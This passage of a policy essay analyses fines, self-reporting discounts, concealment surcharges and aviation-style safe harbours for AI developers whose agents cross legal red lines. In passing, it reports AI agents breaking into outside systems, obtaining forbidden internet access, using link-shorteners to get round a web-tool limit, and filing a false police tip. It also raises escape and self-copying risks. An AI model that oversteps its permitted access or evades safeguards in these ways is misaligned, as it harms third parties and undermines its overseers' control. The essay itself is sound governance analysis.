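The AI Act and SB 53 both punish companies for misleading the authorities as well as for the underlying breach. The AI Act's maximum fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99 covers most violations, including banned practices such as certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring. Article 101 covers makers of general-purpose models, and the Commission could not impose fines under it until 2 August 2026, after the July disclosures. The table applies both laws to a hypothetical company with a turnover of €10 billion.

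| Law | Violation | Maximum fine | For a turnover of €10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 99 | Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €700 million |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Giving national authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million |
| AI Act, Article 101 | Breaking the duties of a general-purpose model provider | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
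| AI Act, Article 101 | Refusing the Commission information or misleading it | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
| SB 53 | Breaking the company's own published safety framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| SB 53 | Not reporting a critical safety incident, or misleading the public about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | $1 million |

For a banned practice, hiding adds at most a seventh to the fine. Suppose that a company that confesses pays the full €700 million, and one that lies and gets caught pays €800 million. If fines are all it cares about, lying is cheaper unless the chance of getting caught exceeds 87.5 per cent. In general, if *F* is the fine for the breach and *M* is the extra fine for misleading the authority, hiding is cheaper whenever the probability of detection is below

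*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

For a general-purpose model provider, *F* and *M* are both €300 million, so the threshold is 50 per cent if the Commission can add the two fines together. If a single 3 per cent cap covers both, a company already facing the maximum risks no further fine by lying, and hiding is cheaper at any probability of detection below 100 per cent. Under SB 53, the threshold is also 50 per cent if there is one violation of each kind. But these fines would hardly affect the decision, since a company of this size earns $1 million in about an hour.

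A company can hide an incident without lying, by saying nothing until an authority asks. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, which makes silence itself a breach. But the Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm to people, critical infrastructure, property or fundamental rights, so the companies could argue that a break-in that exposed some credentials and a few hundred database rows does not qualify. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, counted from the day they discover it, so a developer can avoid the deadline by not searching its logs.

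Anthropic's July accidents probably had well below a 50 per cent chance of being detected, since the organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Suppose the chance was 10 per cent, and an authority could fine the imaginary company €300 million for the accident and another €300 million for misleading the authority. Hiding the accident would then carry an expected fine of €60 million. Confessing would be cheaper only if the fine after a confession were below €60 million, a fifth of the maximum for the accident.

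An authority could well be that lenient, because these figures are upper limits and neither company intended to hack anybody. Under Article 99, authorities must consider how they learned of a violation, and in particular whether the company reported it. Article 101, which would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, does not list this factor, but it does require the fine to be proportionate. The Commission could therefore reward candour in these cases, but a company deciding whether to report a violation cannot count on it.

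Concealment can also do a company much harm beyond fines. If caught lying, it may lose customers and staff, and American prosecutors could charge it with fraud. A company about to sell shares has another reason to be candid, because investors can sue over risks it knew about and concealed. These harms may be greater than anything in the table, but companies cannot look them up in a statute.

### Signs of caution since the summer

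AI companies' reports have not become rarer. We would expect rarer, slower or vaguer reports if investigations were already making the companies secretive. Curi and colleagues noted in October that such posts had multiplied over the previous few weeks, and Anthropic promised to publish them more often. The companies were also reporting smaller matters. Anthropic considered the behaviour in its October report much less severe than the earlier intrusions, and some of it consisted only of using link-shortening services to get round a limit on a web tool.

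This is the opposite of what the argument predicts, but the companies did not necessarily become more candid. After July both searched old records and found a backlog, so the number of reports would have risen even if they had published a smaller share of what they found. Outside researchers uncovered some of OpenAI's September incidents, so the company had less choice about disclosing them.

The reports have become vaguer in one respect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) names none of the organisations affected and gives less detail about each case than the company usually would. Anthropic says that the organisations asked for this and that details could expose weaknesses in their systems, which is plausible. The July report had not named the victims either. The public learned the number of visa applications from the State Department,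 and according to CBS News, the Philadelphia police announced the false tip themselves a few hours before the report appeared. If these agencies had said nothing, outsiders would know only that a model had submitted "a sensitive form".

In August, Anthropic refused to give Casar its logs. This is another sign of caution, but the company had already publicly disclosed the intrusions, and the FTC's subpoenas were not yet public. Companies often publish an account and withhold the raw records, and the logs might have exposed the victims. Anthropic had promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and to give METR access to all the transcripts.

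Both companies plainly have lawyers thinking about legal exposure. According to Axios, Anthropic said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* that the company also warned, in an October securities filing, that its public statements on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations, enforcement, licensing limits and even action against its employees' visas. Companies list every conceivable risk in such filings to protect themselves from shareholders, and this warning is more about political retaliation for Anthropic's opinions than punishment for its accidents. But it shows that Anthropic kept publishing even though it sees a legal danger in speaking publicly about safety.

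The companies made every disclosure in the table before any regulator had fined them for an accident. OpenAI and Anthropic may have known about the FTC's investigation before the public did, so the October reports may have come under some threat, though still a vague one. The record therefore shows that two companies would confess when the expected fine was low, when one victim had already raised the alarm, and when a rival had gone first. It covers less than five months and cannot show what they would do after a fine of several hundred million euros.

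Accidents that outsiders discover would make a better test. If victims or evaluators find an intrusion after the first large fine, investigators can check the developer's records to see whether it already knew and, if so, how long it had kept quiet. They can also check whether the developer was still searching its logs as thoroughly as Anthropic did after finding its fourth intrusion, because a company that fears what it might find could cut back its searches long before it lies about the results.

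## How AI red lines could be enforced without losing sight of breaches

Lower fines would give developers less reason to stop searching their logs, but they would also weaken the ban. An authority can partly avoid this conflict by fining developers less for breaches they report than for breaches it discovers itself, and by finding more breaches without their help.

### A lower fine for those who report

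Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large a self-reporting discount should be. In their model, an authority inspects some of the population and fines every violator it finds. A violator who cares only about the average outcome reports himself if the reduced fine is no more than the full fine multiplied by the chance of detection.

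Suppose 40 of 100 firms break a rule, inspectors visit one firm in five, and the full fine is €12 million. A violator who keeps quiet expects to pay €2.4 million. If the authority charges €2.4 million to any firm that reports itself, all 40 have reason to do so. The expected penalty is unchanged, so the same firms break the rule. But inspectors now need to visit only one in five of the 60 firms that have not reported themselves, or 12 firms instead of 20.

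The discount for confessing should therefore be larger when detection is less likely. A suspect who confesses before the police have any evidence should get a much bigger reduction than one who confesses when they have nearly solved the case. Inspections also have to continue, because a violator who runs no risk of being caught will not volunteer for even a reduced penalty. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small to persuade people to confess, and the same seems true of the halved bans that sport offers to dopers who confess.

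Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, adds that violators who report themselves save the cost of hiding, so the authority can sometimes deter offences with less enforcement effort. A violator who wants recognition will accept a still higher fine. In the earlier worked example, a company facing a sanction of 12 loses 2 if it announces the breach and gains 0.6 if it hides it. If *R* is the fine for a breach that the company reports publicly, reporting is better than hiding when

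*R* < *qS* + *c* + *r*.

The expected sanction for hiding, *qS*, is 2.4, hiding costs 1, and recognition is worth 6, so the fine for reporting must stay below their total of 9.4. If it is just under that, the company reports and still gains about 0.6. The authority hears of every breach instead of one in five, and collects about 9.4 for each instead of an average of 2.4.

Most of that 9.4 comes from recognition, so the discount must be far bigger for a breach that brings none. The company will pay at most 3.4 if the report is confidential, and at most 0.4 if publicity would do it harm worth 3.

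A discount can also be too large. The fame-seeker in the earlier example, who values the act itself at only 1.5, refrains at a sanction of 12 but would commit and announce the breach if the fine for reporting it fell below 7.5. A fine between 7.5 and 9.4 therefore brings the hidden breaches into the open without encouraging stunts. A real authority would struggle to set a fine in that range, because it would not know the numbers and they would differ between companies.

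Companies would differ most in their risk of getting caught. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, found that when this risk varies, the best scheme draws reports only from violators whose risk is high enough. Discounts for reporting therefore work worst on the best-hidden breaches. In the example, a company with a one-in-twenty risk would pay at most 7.6 to report, so it would stay silent if the fine for reporting were 9.

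The cartel experiments are the best evidence for discounts, but the cartel members also feared that a partner would confess first. An AI developer working alone has no such partner, although it may fear that an employee or contractor will report it first.

A harder objection is that the fine of 9.4 leaves the company just as willing to commit the breach. Kaplow and Shavell wrote about harms such as pollution, where society may tolerate some violations if the violators pay for them, but nobody should be able to buy permission to cross a red line. The benefit of the discount is early information. Kaplow and Shavell mention that prompt news of a toxic spill can help limit the damage, and a regulator who learns that a forbidden system is running may likewise be able to get it shut down.

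### A higher fine for those who hide

An extra penalty for hiding a breach can deter the breach as well as the hiding. At a sanction of 12, a company that hides a breach gains 0.6 on average. The authority catches one hidden breach in five, so an extra penalty above 3 makes hiding unprofitable. Announcing the breach still loses the company 2, so it doesn't commit the breach.

But a surcharge can also lead the company to buy better concealment, as a penalty for hiding did in the earlier example. Suppose it could pay 2.3 instead of 1 to cut its risk of being caught from 0.2 to 0.1. Without a surcharge, the better concealment is not worth the extra money. With a surcharge of 4, the company would lose 0.2 by breaching with the cheaper concealment but still gain 0.1 with the better one. The surcharge must exceed 5 to make the breach unprofitable in both cases.

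Stanley (1995), in *Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime*, proposed a surcharge that depends on how much the violator concealed. In the example, the authority would add more than 3 for cheap concealment and more than 5 for the better kind. Stanley showed that if the authority can easily tell how much a captured offender concealed, it should never leave him a reason to conceal anything. For instance, a police officer who stops a speeding driver can see the radar detector on the dashboard. Where officers cannot tell, Stanley would make the means of concealment more expensive or illegal, as American states do with forged driving licences.

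Sanchirico doubted that courts could grade cover-ups in this way, and he is probably right about shredded files and coached witnesses. A gap in a legally required record is much easier to see. If developers had to keep complete logs of what their AI agents do, a missing month would be evidence of concealment. The duty would also cover developers who avoid creating incriminating evidence.

A surcharge is useless against a company that the basic fine would already bankrupt. A fair surcharge would apply only to breaches the company knew about, which is another reason to require good records.

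### Finding breaches without the violator's help

Discounts and surcharges both work better when the authority finds more hidden breaches. In the example, with a sanction of 12, the company stops hiding breaches once its risk of being caught exceeds 25 per cent, even without a surcharge.

AI agents leave unusually detailed traces. Justin Boitano, a vice-president at the chip company Nvidia, compares the software through which an agent acts to an aircraft's flight recorder, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). He wants cybersecurity experts to have access to these recordings after an accident. Regulators could also appoint auditors to search them before anyone reports an accident. Such large searches are possible, since Anthropic has already searched about 481 million records. An outside auditor would decide when to start and stop a search, which Anthropic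 decided for itself.

An audit of logs would miss a system that the developer had left out of them. Records of computing use would help expose it, because a large training run occupies many chips for a long time. Auditors could already compare a developer's declared projects with its cloud bills and electricity use, but this check would be crude and could easily miss a small forbidden experiment.

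Developers can reasonably object that logs contain trade secrets and customers' data, and that an office holding every developer's logs would attract spies. Auditors could partly address these concerns by reading the logs on each company's premises and taking away only their findings.

Outsiders can also report what they see. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries. It cites an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the federal database. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten other systems contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7 per cent of the reports and add details to another 7 per cent. For AI, the equivalent sources would include customers, cloud providers and victims such as Hugging Face.

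Insiders know the most about a breach. If each colleague again has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, hiding it at a sanction of 12 stops being worthwhile once six colleagues know, because the company's risk of exposure reaches about 26 per cent. If legal protection doubles each colleague's chance to 10 per cent, three colleagues are enough. The company can respond by telling fewer people, but a large training run needs many people.

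Protecting insiders matters most when they fear their own side, as they did in the Russian doping scheme. Cash rewards might bring in more witnesses, but in the cartel experiments, students formed cartels in order to be paid for reporting them. An employee who expects a percentage of the fine may likewise wait for the breach to grow. Protection against dismissal and prosecution creates less of that temptation, so it is the safer first step.

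Angelucci and Han, who study the theory of corporate crime, note that schemes for employees who report their own firm's wrongdoing are rare, and that existing ones have no systematic way of deciding what the firm should then pay. Lawmakers therefore have little experience to draw on. If a firm had to pay the full fine whenever an employee reported first, it would have a good reason to race its own employees to report, as cartel partners race each other.

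### What pilots get for reporting

The best-known safe harbour is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has taken reports from American pilots, controllers and mechanics since 1976. It followed a crash in December 1974 that killed all 92 people aboard a TWA airliner approaching Washington. The crew had been unsure how low their instructions allowed them to descend. United Airlines had already told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that some of its crews found the same instructions confusing, but the FAA did not know what to do with the information, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*.

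The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union said the FAA could not be the recipient because it also punished pilots. So the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead.

A pilot who files a report puts his name on a detachable strip. NASA stamps the strip with the time, sends it back to him and keeps no copy, according to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The agency then removes everything else that could identify him before it adds the report to its database. The FAA promises not to ask for his name. If it learns of the violation from somebody else, it can still investigate and record a finding against him, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

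- He broke the rule inadvertently.
- The violation did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found him in violation during the previous five years.
- He can prove that he sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the day when he noticed it or should have noticed it.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. "Accident" is used narrowly here, for events such as a crash with serious injuries or substantial damage. NASA says its analysts may not also work for the FAA or an airline.

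*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites testimony that reports rose roughly tenfold when NASA took over the reporting programme from the FAA. In an earlier FAA programme on near misses, which ran from 1968 to 1971, reports fell sharply after the agency withdrew immunity. Both claims come from aviation groups that were defending their members' immunity at the time, and the tenfold rise is hard to reconcile with the recollection that the programme NASA took over had received no reports. But the pattern is plausible. The FAA had apparently offered to waive penalties in that programme too, which suggests that pilots cared about who received their reports.

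In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. The agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and Bond said immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. A congressman replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed only because the FAA had not checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed.

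They compromised. Until then, one report had protected everybody involved in an incident, including people who had not filed it. Now it protected only the person who filed it, and only if that person had no earlier violation. Eisenbraun worried that fewer people would report. In 2017, however, the system received 94,302 reports, compared with more than 5,000 a year in the late 1970s. This shows that a reporting system can flourish without protecting repeat offenders or colleagues who stay silent, though not that the narrower immunity worked better, since growth in air traffic and online filing probably account for some of the rise. According to AOPA, about 42 per cent of the reports don't involve broken rules, so many people file without needing the waiver.

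### What AI has so far

On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a draft plan for an AI counterpart, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, Hugging Face and other members of an industry alliance wrote the draft. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites the aviation system as an example of learning from failures.

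Members would report any incident in which an AI system enters somebody else's system without permission, exposes confidential information or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects a mistake. They would also report some near misses and preserve the agent's records. Customers would be told of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The exchange would receive a confidential report within four business days. A public account would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90.

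Under the draft, an honest mistake does not excuse anybody from reporting, even if the developer thought its model was inside a simulation. This would cover the 2026 intrusions much more clearly than current state law does. Yet SAFE has no formal safe harbour, and its backers hope that the custom of sharing information in cybersecurity will be enough without one.

SAFE also lacks a neutral public body to receive reports. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once reported himself to NASA after misunderstanding a controller and clipping restricted airspace. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he points out that NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in the reports, whereas SAFE would belong to its participating organisations and admit governments only as observers. He proposes keeping reports confidential but publishing their lessons by default. An industry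 exchange cannot waive a government's penalties, so a safe harbour from them would need legislation.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends legislation to protect developers from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. Wei and Heim, in research for RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explain why a single scheme is unlikely to be enough. Reporting can aim to learn from failures or to hold somebody responsible for them, but few schemes do both, because a company will not volunteer information to an office that may fine it. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another through which citizens can trigger audits. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

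The White House's disclosure task force mixes learning with punishment, since the head of the FTC helps to lead it.

State laws concentrate on accountability and cover very little. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) write that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable incident identically, and that three of the four categories require actual harm. A report needs little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would extend the duty to unreleased models and to signs of danger that have not yet hurt anyone, and give officials power to investigate further. They would also let companies combine and anonymise minor reports, so that no company suffers for looking hard for incidents. At present, they warn, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate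 less.

Wei and Heim describe bills in Congress from 2024 that proposed voluntary reporting through NIST, the federal standards institute. An academic plan, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), would make reporting compulsory after deployment for incidents that could threaten national security. It borrows from nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences.

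Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to tell one another about vulnerabilities, attacks and dangerous capabilities, although Future of Life Institute (2025) found few details of how this works. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against treating such exchanges as a substitute for incident reporting, which has a different purpose.

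### Why accidents and deliberate breaches need different rules

Suppose a developer discovers that its model has broken into a stranger's system. The developer gained nothing from the accident, and publicity would do it harm worth 2. If it keeps quiet, its only risk is a one-in-five chance of a sanction of 12, or 2.4 on average. It will therefore report the accident only if the fine for doing so is below 0.4, so a discount large enough to make it report is almost the same as immunity.

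Giving developers immunity for accidents they report does little harm, because nobody causes an accident in order to report it. Immunity could still make developers less careful, since they would save money on safeguards without risking a fine. The law can limit this by waiving only the government's penalty and leaving victims free to sue.

Granting the same immunity for deliberate breaches would make the ban ineffective. The company in the worked example would gain 10 by crossing the red line and announcing it, just as it would with no sanction. The aviation waiver excludes deliberate violations for this reason, and any AI version would have to exclude them too.

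The line between the two is not always clear. AOPA's *Legal Briefing* describes a pilot who flew into cloud without clearance and filed his report correctly, but lost the waiver because the judges found that he could have foreseen the violation. The FAA's rules do not mention foreseeability. A similar ruling could have gone against OpenAI, where one team had seen agents getting forbidden internet access weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. If a company can lose its immunity because it had warning signs, its staff have a reason not to write them down. A wiser rule would protect companies that investigate and record warnings, but not those that ignore them.

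Aviation's ten-day deadline runs from when the pilot noticed the violation or should have noticed it. The same rule for AI would improve on California's deadline, because a developer could not postpone it by leaving its logs unread. But aviation's five-year limit suits an individual pilot better than a company that runs millions of agents, which might lose its protection within a week. The law could instead refuse immunity to a company that repeats a fault it has already reported but not repaired.

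Even a well-designed safe harbour would work less well for AI than for aviation. One reader of Accascina's article noted that controllers and radar operators can see what an aircraft does without any report. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace knows that somebody has probably noticed, which makes the waiver valuable to him. Often nobody outside the company sees a model misbehave on its developer's own computers, so the developer gains less from immunity. A safe harbour for AI therefore depends more on independent audits, though people often propose the two as alternatives.

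### The case against leniency

The same reader also thought that lawmakers and voters would be reluctant to offer AI companies immunity after a summer of escaped agents, and he was probably right. People who see a company break into a hospital's computers, confess and pay nothing may conclude that the rules aren't meant to be enforced. The FAA partly addresses this problem because it can record a violation even when it waives the penalty. An AI authority could go further and publish the finding with the company's name, but this would make companies less willing to report.

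If a legislature can make the penalty severe enough, it may not need to hear about breaches, because there will be hardly any. In the worked example, a sanction above 15 stops the company from committing any breach, so no discount is necessary.

Setting a penalty high enough to deter breaches altogether is defensible when violators have a great deal to lose and many witnesses around them. But the legislature has to know how high that is, and a penalty that falls slightly short gives the worst result, because the breach goes ahead in secret. Large fines worked in the cartel experiments partly because partners could betray each other, so a high sanction is much safer once the law protects whistleblowers.

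### Proof before deployment

All these remedies come too late if the harm is irreversible. Neither a confession nor a fine helps once a system has escaped human control. For red lines of this kind, a better approach is to make the developer prove in advance that its system will not cross them, as the scientists at IDAIS asked. The developer would submit its tests, independent evaluators would try to make the system misbehave, and the authority would grant or refuse permission.

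Under this arrangement, a developer who has said nothing has no permission, so the authority no longer has to guess what silence means. Honest developers also identify themselves by applying, so inspectors can concentrate on those who haven't applied, much as Kaplow and Shavell's inspectors can ignore firms that report. Rebrikov's case suggests that even a maverick may declare his plans early if he can ask someone for permission and has some chance of getting it.

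Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that testing before release has limits, because many risks depend on context and may appear only afterwards. No finite set of tests can show that a model will never try to copy itself. The Hugging Face intrusion happened before any release, so permission would have to come in stages, starting before the riskiest experiments.

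A developer can also skip the application and build the system in secret. Heavy penalties for doing so would give it a reason to hide, and the authority would again need audits, computing records and whistleblowers. But prior approval leaves the authority fewer developers to search for. Where the harm is irreversible, prior approval also matters more than the size of the penalty, because it is the only one of these measures meant to prevent honest mistakes. Accident reports can still show evaluators what to test for next.

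### Agreements between states

No authority can grant a government immunity that other governments must respect. Even if a treaty organisation forgave a state that confessed to a forbidden training run, the state's rivals could still impose sanctions or bomb the data centre. Similarly, no court can make a powerful state pay a surcharge for hiding a breach.

Detection is therefore even more important between states than within one. Satellites, inspections and defectors can expose a breach without the violator's goodwill, and offering asylum to foreign AI engineers makes it riskier for their governments to conceal a programme.

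Governments could still exchange information about accidents if they kept this separate from accusations of cheating. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects for weapons work, also runs three incident-reporting systems, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors (Wei and Heim). For AI, the legal basis for such exchanges is patchy. Arnold and Llerena write that the EU's AI Act allows officials to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, while some American states restrict what their agencies may pass on about companies' internal use of AI. Diplomats and researchers discussed enforceable red lines and how to prepare for serious incidents at a closed-door roundtable in Athens, according to The Future Society (2026).

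An international treaty can also discourage companies from reporting to their national regulators. If a treaty obliged governments to forward every accident report with the company's name, a company that trusted its own regulator might still keep quiet for fear of foreign sanctions. A treaty would do better to require each state to run a safe harbour and share only anonymised lessons from the reports.

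The table matches each kind of violator to the remedy that the evidence favours.

| Violator | Remedy | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker of fame | Full penalty for announced breaches, and a lawful route to the same recognition | The worked example, and Rebrikov's decision to ask for permission | Fails if the breach is also worth having in secret |
| Commercial developer who breaks the rule deliberately | Prior approval, audits and protected whistleblowers, then a high penalty with a discount for early reports | Models of self-reporting, and the cartel experiments | Small projects with few witnesses can escape |
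| State programme | Inspections, intelligence and a credible offer for giving the programme up | Libya in 2003 | Nobody can guarantee the offer |
| Accidental violator | Safe harbour with an independent recipient, and compulsory logs | The growth of aviation reporting under NASA | Weak without outside detection, and "inadvertent" is open to dispute |
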